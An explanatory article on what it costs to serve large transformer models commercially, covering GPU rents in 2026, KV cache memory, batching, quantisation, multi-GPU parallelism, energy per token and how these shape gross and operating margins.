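# What it costs to run large transformer models in commercial products, and how that cost shapes margins

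## What does a company pay for when it runs a large model?

Large transformer models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind a growing number of coding assistants, search tools and customer-service bots. The transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Companies spend money on both training and inference. Training sets the model's internal numbers using huge amounts of text, and mostly happens before customers use the model. Inference, also called serving, is running the finished model to answer requests, and every request adds to the cost.

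Most of the cost of running a large model goes to GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many multiplications at once. Companies buy them or rent them by the hour from cloud providers. CF Benchmarks (2026), a publisher of reference prices for financial markets, wrote that firms training and serving AI models increasingly plan their budgets around compute cost rather than headcount or general infrastructure. The share of revenue spent on these chips strongly affects whether an AI product makes money.

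### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a shopper types a question into an online store's support bot. The bot's software puts the store's instructions and the shopper's recent orders before the question, bringing the text to perhaps 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word, and providers bill by the token. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and does all its work on these vectors.

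The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token pick up information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three shorter lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those weights. This is how the "it" in "it won't charge" can take on information from the word "laptop" two sentences back. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from the likely ones.

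All 1,000 input tokens can go through the layers together, because the whole input is there from the start. This single pass, called prefill, produces the first token of the answer. The next phase, called decode, produces the remaining tokens one per pass, because each new token depends on the one before. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes one prefill pass and 299 decode passes.

In every decode pass, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to process the newest one. These don't change once the model has computed them, so the serving software keeps them in the GPU's memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Without the cache, the GPU would have to reprocess the full text for each new token. In the shopper's case, it would process about 345,000 tokens instead of 1,299.

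The cache takes up memory, though, and it grows with every token until the answer is done. For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released openly in 2024, each token adds about a third of a megabyte. The shopper's exchange ends up using a little over 0.4 gigabytes. If a user pastes in a 100,000-token contract, the cache takes up about 33 gigabytes for as long as the answer takes.

Input and output tokens use different resources. According to *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026), input tokens take up KV cache, while output tokens add the cost of sequential decoding. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. The customer may never see these tokens, but each one takes a decode pass like any other output token. In an example from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, a support bot writes 100 reasoning tokens for every 50 tokens of visible reply, so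 the customer never sees two thirds of its output.

### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

The GPU features that matter here are arithmetic speed (how many multiplications and additions it can do per second), memory capacity (how many gigabytes it can hold close to the processor), and memory bandwidth (how fast numbers move from that memory to the processor). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that much of the rental market still uses as its reference, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, holds 80 gigabytes, and moves 3.35 terabytes a second.

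The largest thing in the memory is usually the model itself. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training has set, and the layers' work is mostly multiplying token vectors by parameters. The size in gigabytes is simple to work out:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 140 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes one H100 holds. If engineers round every parameter to a single byte, the model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits, leaving at most 10 gigabytes for the KV caches of all current users.

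Parameter count is a less reliable guide to how much arithmetic a model does than it used to be, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic and the data moved between memory and processor, but all trillion parameters still have to be in memory because any of them might be needed for the next token.

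Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the chip. An H100 can do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one two-byte parameter from memory. A prefill pass over 1,000 tokens uses each parameter it fetches about 2,000 times (a multiplication and an addition for each token), so the processor is the bottleneck. A decode pass for a single user fetches the same parameters but uses each only twice, so the processor is idle nearly all the time. O'Reilly also describes reading the input as short and limited by computation, and writing the output as longer and limited by memory. The standard remedy is to decode for many users in the same pass, so that each parameter is fetched once for all of them. The number of users one GPU can serve in a pass depends mainly on the memory left for their caches.

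A token has no fixed cost. According to Wu and Deng, the cost varies with the phase, the length of the text, the other requests in the same pass, what is already in the cache, and memory bandwidth. Any single figure for the cost of a token is therefore an average over a particular mix of work.

### From dollars an hour to dollars a token

The average cost per token is still useful, and a company can calculate it from the hardware's cost per hour and its throughput, which is the total number of tokens it produces per second across all users.

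cost per million tokens = price of a GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

If a company rents a GPU for $2 an hour and gets 500 tokens a second from it, the GPU produces 500 × 3,600 = 1.8 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $1.11 per million. O'Reilly instead counts tokens per dollar, which is 900,000 in this example. Doubling the throughput halves the cost per token, as does halving the rent.

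The formula is easy to misuse, mostly because people differ on which tokens to count. If the 500 tokens a second are output tokens only, the GPU generates 6,000 of the shopper's 300-token answers in an hour, at about 0.03 cents each. If the rate also includes input tokens, at 1,000 per request, the same GPU handles fewer than 1,400 requests an hour and each one costs over four times as much. Vendors quote throughput both ways. The formula is also accurate only if the GPU is busy for the entire hour, which it seldom is in a real product.

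O'Reilly points out that the usual accounting covers the lease or purchase of the GPUs but omits the engineers who debug and patch the system, because even well-run organisations find their hours hard to track. Electricity is a small cost. In O'Reilly's example, a server drawing 1,000 watts produces 3,000 tokens a second, or 10.8 million per kilowatt-hour. At the American average of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 1.6 cents per million tokens. If the server cost $2 an hour to rent, the rent, which normally includes power, would come to about 19 cents per million. Power matters more as a limit on how many chips a data centre can run.

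### What a GPU rents for in late 2026

Two dollars per GPU-hour is a low estimate by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two rental prices for the H100 in mid-October. An index of actual transactions at "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. Using the advertised rate in the cost formula would therefore overstate what many buyers pay. At 500 tokens a second, $2.74 per GPU-hour works out to $1.52 per million tokens, and $3.53 works out to $1.96.

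The price also depends on the length of the contract. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists one-year H100 contracts at $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025, typically with a quarter of the money paid up front. By April 2026 the range was $2.10 to $2.70. From February 2026 on, H100s without a contract were sold out. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article from that spring, SemiAnalysis put the rise at 40 percent, which agrees with its own table, and attributed it to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude models and for open models from Chinese companies, along with demand for chips from newly funded AI laboratories.

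One-year contract prices for the four-year-old chip climbed in early 2026, which was unusual because its rents had been falling since 2023. SemiAnalysis' composite index, a blend of prices across many clouds, was $6.62 in 2023 and hardly moved during the climb, going from $2.82 in January 2026 to $2.80 in March. The composite gives the most weight to the biggest clouds, whose posted prices probably change slowly. A buyer looking only at that index would have missed the shortage.

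Newer chips cost more to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Its median for the newest group of GPUs was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. Some of that increase may come from more expensive models joining the listings, since each month's median covers whatever is on offer. A higher rent doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost per token, because a chip at $5.45 an hour costs about the same per token as an H100 at $2.74 if it produces twice as many tokens per second.

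### Gross margin and operating margin

Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the product, as a share of revenue. For an AI product, the direct cost is mainly inference, which includes rent on the serving GPUs (or depreciation if the company owns them), power and data-centre space. Direct costs usually also include customer support and payment fees. A company that builds on another company's model pays that provider instead of paying for GPUs.

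Operating margin also subtracts costs that don't rise with each sale. These include training new models, which counts as research and development, along with researchers' salaries, marketing and administration. A company with $100 million of revenue, $40 million of serving costs and $90 million of training, salaries and marketing has a gross margin of 60 percent and an operating margin of minus 30 percent. A company can count GPU time for free users as a direct cost, or as marketing on the theory that those users are future customers, and the choice can change its reported gross margin by a lot.

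Once a company has written a conventional program such as a spreadsheet, each additional user adds only a little storage and server time, and heavy users cost barely more than light ones. Large sellers of subscription software commonly report gross margins of roughly 70 to 90 percent. Heavy users of an AI product can cost much more than light ones. O'Reilly estimates that a typical customer-service exchange uses under a few hundred tokens, while a deep-research or complex coding task uses tens of thousands. At $1.11 per million tokens, 300 tokens cost about a thirtieth of a cent and 50,000 cost more than 5 cents. If both customers pay the same flat subscription and the second runs such tasks all day, the company can lose money on that customer. O'Reilly says this is why services cap daily tokens or restrict research tools even on paid plans.

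Meanwhile, token prices have been falling. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, contrasts the rise in GPU rents during 2026 with a plunge in what users pay per token, which he attributes to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that the industry's costs exceed its revenue and that the gap is widening. For example, a company that sells tokens at $3 per million and makes them for $1.11 has a gross margin of 63 percent. If its GPU rent rises from $2.00 to $2.74 an hour, the margin drops to 49 percent. If it also cuts its selling price to $1.50, the margin falls just below zero.

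But Phillips' comparison of rents and selling prices leaves out a third number, the tokens each GPU produces in an hour. If the company in the example raised its GPU's output from 500 tokens a second to 685, the extra tokens would cover the whole increase in rent.

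## How many tokens can one GPU produce?

Those examples assumed 500 tokens a second. Real GPUs produce anywhere from about twenty to many thousands, depending on the model, the length of the texts and the number of users they serve at once. For a large model, the first limit is usually memory capacity, because the memory has to hold the model. The next is memory bandwidth, which limits decoding speed, followed by arithmetic speed, which limits how fast the chip processes new input.

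### Memory, bandwidth, arithmetic

Llama 3 70B is too big for one H100 at 16 bits per parameter. A company can spread it over several GPUs or store each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. The 8-bit version takes up 70 of the card's 80 gigabytes.

Every decode pass has to read the model's weights (the parameters that the layers multiply by) from memory into the processor. A mixture-of-experts model reads only the weights that the current tokens need. Each pass also reads the KV cache of every request in the batch. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the 8-bit model's 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 21 milliseconds. This limits a single user to 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

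In tests with one user at a time, GPUs reach roughly two-thirds of the speed that their memory bandwidth would allow. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran 8-bit Llama 3.1 70B on one H100 and got 1,024 tokens in 32.8 seconds, or 31 a second. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same chip and measured 140 tokens a second, compared with the roughly 204 that bandwidth would allow at 16 bits. Li (2026), in *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20*, ran a 4-bit model with 72 billion parameters on a cheaper 48-gigabyte card with about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth. It produced 16.6 tokens a second, against a ceiling of about 24.

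Arithmetic speed limits how fast a GPU can read input. Llama 70B needs two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, for each input token. An H100 can therefore process at most about 7,100 input tokens a second, so an 8,000-token document takes more than a second.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) found that the main matrix multiplications kept an H100's processor 73 to 97 percent busy in prefill and 6.5 to 12.7 percent busy in decode, with at most eight requests at a time. These figures overstate the useful work because the H100 multiplies in blocks of 64 rows, and in decode each request supplies one row. With 32 requests, measured utilization was about 72 percent although half of every block was empty, so an operator relying on that figure would overestimate how full the GPU was.

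### Why companies decode for many users at once

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for how much batching can save in the simplest case, a model on one chip working on short texts:

time per pass = the larger of (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

The first term doesn't depend on the batch size. While the second term is smaller, each extra request adds a token per pass without lengthening the pass, and the cost per token falls in proportion. Beyond that point, a bigger batch slows every request without raising total throughput. For 8-bit weights on an H100, the two terms are equal at about 148 requests. Llama 70B would then produce about 7,100 tokens a second, at 8 cents per million tokens if the GPU rents for $2 an hour.

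Verma's test on Qwen3-8B shows the first part of that curve. The prompts were school mathematics problems, answers were limited to 256 tokens, and all the requests were queued from the start. Verma assumed a price of $4 an hour, but the costs below are calculated at $2.

| Requests in the batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | $3.98 |
| 8 | 947 | $0.59 |
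| 32 | 3,377 | $0.16 |
| 128 | 10,230 | $0.05 |

Processing eight requests at once instead of one raised output almost sevenfold and added only 5 percent to the latency. With 128 requests, output was 73 times that of a single request, and latency rose by about half. These are best cases, because a real service rarely has 128 requests queued at the right moment.

Larger models slow down sooner as users are added. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, on one H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. Going from one user to 128 raised total output from 188 to 3,968 tokens a second and cut each user's speed from 188 to 31. One likely reason is that different users' tokens need different parts of such a model, so the GPU has to read more of the weights for a bigger batch.

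Erdil's simple case leaves out the KV caches, and for long texts they stop the batch from growing long before arithmetic does. The cache for one token takes:

layers × key-value heads × values per head × 2 (a key and a value) × bytes per value

For Llama 3 70B, the key-value cache takes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes per token, or about 328 kilobytes. A request holding 8,192 tokens needs 2.7 gigabytes. A batch of 148 such requests would need nearly 400 gigabytes for the caches alone, about five times the H100's memory.

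The formula agrees well with what serving software reports. When Verma loaded Qwen3-14B on an H100, the software had room for 245,088 tokens of cache. At 164 kilobytes a token, that cache takes 40 gigabytes. Adding the 30 gigabytes of weights gives about the amount of memory Verma had allowed the software to use. Verma calculates that the cache holds 119 requests of 2,048 tokens, or 7 of 32,768.

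### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

These limits let us calculate a ceiling for decoding. Suppose every request holds 8,192 tokens, and the GPU rents for $2 an hour and only decodes.

| | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Room for caches | 10 GB | 45 GB |
| Requests that fit | 3 | 16 |
| Data read in each pass | 78 GB | 78 GB |
| Time per pass | 23.3 ms | 23.3 ms |
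| Tokens per second | 129 | 688 |
| Cost per million tokens | $4.31 | $0.81 |

Halving the weights raised output more than fivefold because the GPU could serve more users at once. The space for caches grew from 10 gigabytes to 45, a factor of 4.5. The rest of the gain comes from rounding, because 10 gigabytes would hold 3.7 requests but only 3 whole requests fit. In both columns the memory is nearly full, so each pass reads about 78 gigabytes and the GPU completes about 43 passes a second, giving each user about 43 tokens a second.

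Several things push real output below the ceiling. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) uses a measured bandwidth of 3.13 terabytes a second for the H100, which would lower the ceiling from 688 tokens a second to about 640. Serving software also reserves some memory as working space. Verma let it use 85 percent of the card's memory, and at that limit the 8-bit model would leave almost no room for caches. Prefill takes time too. If 7,168 of each request's 8,192 tokens are input, the GPU spends about a second per request reading them and about a second and a half writing the other 1,024. Output falls to around 410 tokens a second and the cost rises to $1.36.

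Li's test is a close real counterpart, since it ran a 4-bit model of almost the same size on a single card. Each request had about 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. With ten requests at a time, the card produced 109 tokens a second for 24 hours without a failed request, but one user in twenty waited more than 6.6 seconds for the first token. That throughput was about half of what the card's bandwidth would allow for decoding alone. Sixteen requests at a time gave 127 tokens a second, and 24 gave slightly less. If an H100 also reached half of its bandwidth limit, the 4-bit example would cost about $1.60 per million tokens.

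Verma's comparison of two Qwen3 models, each on its own H100, also shows the effect of limited memory. The 32B model has 2.2 times the parameters of the 14B model, but it was almost four times slower, producing 2,236 tokens a second against 8,750. Its weights take about 66 gigabytes at 16 bits, which probably left room for only a small batch.

The fivefold gain from 4-bit weights applies when the weights nearly fill the card, and in other cases the gain is often much smaller. In the one-user test by Kurtić and colleagues, going from 8 bits to 4 made Llama 70B only 15 percent faster, although the speed would have nearly doubled if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The chip has to expand the 4-bit weights before multiplying by them, and some of the work in each pass doesn't shrink with the weights. On four H100s with many requests, the 8-bit model handled 1.77 times as many queries as the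 16-bit version on average, and the 4-bit model handled 1.55 times as many. Four cards have 320 gigabytes between them, so going from 8 bits to 4 adds only about 14 percent to the room for caches. The 8-bit format also lets the H100 do its arithmetic in 8 bits, at twice the 16-bit speed.

Text length affects throughput about as much as numerical precision does. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects throughput figures for 8-bit Llama 3.1 70B on servers with eight H100s. If those figures count output tokens, dividing by eight gives about 2,180 tokens a second per GPU for 128 tokens in and 2,048 out, and 196 for 20,000 in and 2,000 out. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens would cost 25 cents in the first case and $2.83 in the second.

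Other published rates look much higher because they count input tokens too. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* lists 1,848 tokens a second per H100, at 18 cents per million, with about 20 users each getting 38 tokens a second. Together those users receive only about 760 output tokens a second, so the 1,848 must include input. The test used 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, so each GPU produced about 205 output tokens a second. That is still more than the single-card ceiling of 129, presumably because several GPUs shared one copy of the weights.

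### What fewer bits do to the answers

To quantise a model, engineers split its weights into small groups, often of 128, and round each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced scale. Eight bits allow 256 points and four bits allow 16. If the weights in a group run from −0.4 to 0.4, the 4-bit points are about 0.053 apart, so a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.133. The software stores the point's number for each weight, plus the scale once per group. Better methods run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding so that the errors partly cancel.

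Quantizing a model to 8 bits loses almost no accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models and found the 8-bit floating-point version within the margin of error on most tests. Quantizing the 70B model to 4 bits lowered its score from 84.4 to 84.0 on one set of academic benchmarks and from 41.7 to 40.6 on a harder set, but raised it slightly on one coding test. The 8B model lost a little more.

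Results from 2026 are less uniform. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compares several quantisation tools and finds 8 bits reliable, while accuracy at 4 bits depends heavily on the tool and the task. One 4-bit method often stayed within 2.5 or 5 percent of the original model, but the others lost a lot of accuracy on most tasks. Larger models held up better than small ones. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a first attempt at 4 bits clearly hurt quality. Keeping the last 10 of the model's 40 layers at 8 bits recovered most of the loss.

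The vectors that pass between the layers can also be rounded to 4 bits, but that seems to do more harm than rounding the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model, all with 4-bit weights. With 4-bit vectors the average score fell by 0.74 points, and with 8-bit or 16-bit vectors that loss disappeared. The developers released the version with 4-bit vectors anyway, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do fast 4-bit arithmetic only when both the weights and the vectors are in 4 bits.

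Benchmark scores may miss some of the damage from reducing a model to 4-bit precision. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of models working as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In all ten comparisons the change in final score was within the statistical noise, but the paper argues that these scores hide extra failures along the way because each task leaves room for error. A company that saves money with a 4-bit model should probably count retries and failed steps as well as finished tasks, because each retry also uses tokens.

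### How serving software fills the batch

Early serving systems ran each batch of requests until the longest answer was finished. If one user's answer took 20 tokens and another's took 1,000, the first user's slot sat idle for 980 passes. Orca, a research system from 2022, updated the batch after every pass, so waiting requests could immediately replace finished ones. This is called continuous batching. In Verma's test it produced 17,686 tokens a second, against 10,230 for fixed batches of 128. Some of the difference may come from the continuous batching software holding more than 128 requests at a time.

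Memory was the other source of waste. Because an answer's length couldn't be predicted, servers reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer allowed. The shopper's exchange with the support bot comes to about 1,300 tokens, so a reservation for 8,192 would be 84 percent empty. In 2023 the open-source system vLLM applied paging, a technique from operating systems, to this problem. It divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, that can sit anywhere in memory, and assigns them as the text grows. On the 4-bit Llama model, full reservations leave room for 16 shoppers, while paging leaves room for about a hundred. Each pass reads only the filled part of each cache, so the 16 shoppers could together get about 1,280 tokens a second. Paging raises the decode ceiling to roughly 4,400 and lowers the cost from 43 cents per million tokens to about 13.

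A server that uses paging doesn't reserve memory, so it can run out halfway through an answer. It then has to pause some requests, discard their caches and recompute them later. Operators watch for this because users may notice slower answers before any request fails.

Continuous batching and paged memory are now standard, and much of the current tuning aims to keep prefill from interfering with decode. Processing a long prompt can occupy the GPU for a second or more, which stalls every other user's answer. Many servers therefore split prompts into chunks, run each chunk alongside decode work, and cap the number of tokens per pass. The best cap depends on the model. When Verma raised it from 512 to 2,048 tokens, the average wait for a first token fell from 103 to 72 milliseconds on Qwen3-8B but rose from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds on Qwen3-32B. Another approach is to run prefill and decode on separate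 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-70B Topology Benchmark* includes configurations for both arrangements, with 16 requests per GPU and inputs of 8,192 tokens, but no results.

The software as a whole greatly affects throughput. On one H100, Verma got 24 tokens a second from Qwen3-8B with a general-purpose library handling one request at a time, 654 with the same library and batches of 32, and 13,393 with vLLM. These setups differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous batching or paging.

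A company that doesn't mind slow answers can also choose chips by bandwidth per dollar. Dborin's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* compared one H100 with four RTX 4090 gaming cards that together rented for almost the same price. With 500 requests running at once, the gaming cards produced 23,600 tokens a second and the H100 produced 13,800. But the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so memory was never a limit. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, too little for even the 4-bit version of Llama 70B.

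### Energy per token and energy per request

Serving more users in a pass also spreads the electricity over more tokens, and operators often report joules per token as a measure of efficiency. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, showed in August 2026 why that figure can mislead. They read the energy counters of H100 and H200 GPUs while running small Llama models and some mixture-of-experts models, and fitted a simple equation to the results:

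energy of a batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per decode pass

The fixed part of the energy goes to reading the prompts and setting up the run. A longer answer spreads it over more tokens, so the energy per token falls, but each additional pass still uses energy. With Llama 3.2 1B on an H200, 16 requests and 4,096 tokens of context, raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request cut the energy per token about tenfold, from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but raised the energy for the whole batch about fivefold, from 1.19 kilojoules to 5.93. An operator who looked only at joules per token would miss that increase.

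Batching has less of that problem because it serves more people, but its benefit shrinks as texts get longer. For 10-token answers, going from one request to 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512 tokens of context, but only 1.17 with 4,096. Very long answers raised the energy per token. With Llama 3.1 8B and 16 requests, it rose from 0.55 joules for 128-token answers to 2.36 joules for 8,192-token answers, probably because each pass had to read a growing cache. The simple equation doesn't capture this, and for the shortest answers it was off by as much as 39 percent. The measurements cover only the GPU. They were also made with a general-purpose library, so a tuned serving system would probably use less energy.

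The cost of electricity is still small. Li's card used about 3 joules per output token, or roughly 14 cents of electricity per million tokens at the average American price. Each dollar of hourly rent on the same card adds $2.55 per million tokens.

Energy per request matters most for reasoning tokens, because a model can write many more of them without the answer getting much better. Vellaisamy and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's limit from 64 to 1,024 reasoning tokens on 500 mathematics problems. On an H100, accuracy rose from 26 to 69 percent and energy per request rose 7.4-fold. On easier science questions, the same change added 4 percentage points to a score of 90 percent and used 4.3 times the energy.

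## Why are the largest models spread over many GPUs, and what does a faster answer cost?

Llama 70B fits on a single H100 only after engineers round its weights, and the largest open-weight models are ten or twenty times its size. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s. Garvey (2025) therefore needed two such servers to run the model in *Performance analysis of DeepSeek R1 AI Inference using vLLM on ND-H100-v5*. At 4 bits, the model shrinks to roughly 400 gigabytes and fits in one server.

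Operators also add GPUs for speed. Memory bandwidth limits how fast decode runs, so eight GPUs that each read an eighth of the weights finish a pass much sooner than one GPU reading them all. But the GPUs then have to exchange results, and how long that takes depends on how engineers divide the model.

### Dividing a model between chips

The simplest way to split a model across GPUs is by layer, which is called pipeline parallelism. One GPU holds the first ten layers, the next holds the following ten, and each token's vector passes from one GPU to the next. This needs little traffic between chips, but each token still has to go through every layer in turn, so answers don't arrive any sooner. Erdil argues that on Nvidia's chips its only real use is making a model fit in memory, and that memory capacity is rarely the limit at high speeds. Reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes about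 24 milliseconds, so a GPU that gives each user more than 41 tokens a second doesn't have time to read its whole memory for each token. Memory capacity still matters a great deal for cheap services that run below that speed.

Tensor parallelism divides the work within a layer. Each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and multiplies the token vectors by its slice, and then the GPUs add up their partial results. This speeds up each user's answer, but the GPUs have to stop and exchange numbers several times per layer. Erdil counts four exchanges in a standard transformer layer, or 320 per pass for the 80 layers of Llama 70B.

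Mixture-of-experts models can be divided among GPUs more efficiently. Most layers of DeepSeek-R1 contain 256 experts, which are small separate networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different GPUs and sends each token's vector only to the GPUs that hold its experts. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains why operators spread the experts as widely as they can. Going from eight GPUs to 64 reduces the number of experts each GPU holds per layer from 32 to four, which leaves much more memory for KV caches and so for more users.

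Spreading the model over more GPUs also lets each read from memory serve more tokens. Suppose every GPU serves 256 users. Eight GPUs then process 2,048 tokens per pass, and since each token goes to eight of the 256 experts, an average expert gets 64 tokens. With 72 GPUs, there are 18,432 tokens per pass and an average expert gets 576. The GPUs read an expert's weights once per pass in both cases, so each read serves nine times as many tokens on the larger cluster.

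Some experts are used far more than others, and the other GPUs have to wait for the one that holds a popular expert. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes tests of SGLang, an open-source serving program, on 96 H100s. The SGLang team added 32 extra copies of experts and let software assign each expert to a GPU, which made decoding 2.54 times faster. The software planned the layout using the same kind of text as the test, so a live service whose users change topic would probably gain less.

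Expert parallelism also works badly for small batches, because a few tokens reach only a few experts and most of the GPUs have nothing to do. Erdil's formula for the share of experts in use, assuming tokens choose experts at random, is:

share in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^batch size

For a batch of 32, this gives 64 percent. Patel and colleagues measured 50 to 60 percent, which is consistent with real tokens going to some experts more often than others. They found that tensor parallelism was faster for batches of up to 16, and that expert parallelism became faster at around 32. Large services often combine the two.

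### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Large services often run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, so that long prompts don't stall other users' answers. A prefill machine builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to a decode machine, which generates the answer.

Sending the cache between servers takes time. Patel and colleagues estimate that the cache for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1 is about 500 megabytes. Links between servers typically carry 50 to 100 gigabytes a second per GPU, so sending it over one link takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Llama 70B's cache is more than five times as large per token, so the same prompt would take 27 to 54 milliseconds.

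The operator can also size the prefill and decode groups separately. In Patel and colleagues' tests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, the cheapest setups used up to four prefill machines for each decode machine. The fastest used three or four decode machines for each prefill machine, because each decode machine served only a few users. A service that summarises documents needs more prefill capacity, and one that runs reasoning models needs more decode capacity. If the mix of requests changes, one of the groups may sit partly idle.

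### What the network adds

Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink at up to 900 gigabytes a second in each direction per GPU, roughly ten times the speed of the links between servers. Expert parallelism sends data from every GPU to every other GPU, so it slows down when that data has to travel between servers. Nvidia's newer racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, which lets a model like DeepSeek-R1 run across all of them without relying on the slower network.

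SGLang reduces the time GPUs spend waiting on slower links by splitting each batch in two and computing on one half while the other half's data is in transit. This raised decode output by about a quarter with 256 requests per GPU, but cut it by 27 percent with 32, because the half-batches were too small to use the GPUs well.

Besides bandwidth, speed is limited by latency, the delay before even the shortest message arrives. Erdil uses an estimate of at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange between GPUs. Hundreds of exchanges per token add up to a few milliseconds, and generating 200 tokens a second allows only 5 milliseconds for each token.

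### Erdil's cost model

Erdil's 2025 model calculates how fast and how cheaply a provider could run a given model on a given chip. The inputs are the chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network latency, plus its hourly rent. Erdil first works through a simple version with unlimited network bandwidth. When each batch is no larger than the arithmetic can keep up with, the time for one pass over N GPUs is:

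time per pass = layers × 4 exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

The square root is there because engineers who use many GPUs slice each matrix in both directions, so any one exchange involves only about √N of them. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives:

| GPUs | Time exchanging results | Time reading weights | Tokens per second for one user |
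|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Past 26 GPUs, adding more makes answers slower, so a provider can't buy unlimited speed even if it ignores the cost. The simple version also implies a rule of thumb that a model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Starting from 400 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion. Both were close to what the fastest providers on Nvidia chips offered in 2024.

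In this simple version, the top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service, but real services differ by much more. The full version accounts for the larger gap by limiting the network's bandwidth. GPUs exchange more data as the batch grows, so a provider that wants fast answers has to shrink the batch, and fewer users then share the cost of each read. The full version also covers long texts and mixture-of-experts models, and assumes that chips reach 70 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their memory bandwidth.

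The program then tries many combinations of batch size and cluster size. For each one it works out the time per pass, which gives the speed per user, and the cost:

cost per token = number of GPUs × rent per GPU × time per pass ÷ batch size

Erdil's analysis discards every combination that another one beats on both speed and cost. The remaining combinations form a curve, from which a provider chooses a point. To guess which point, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power. A power of about 3 fitted the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, which would make a token that arrives twice as fast worth eight times as much.

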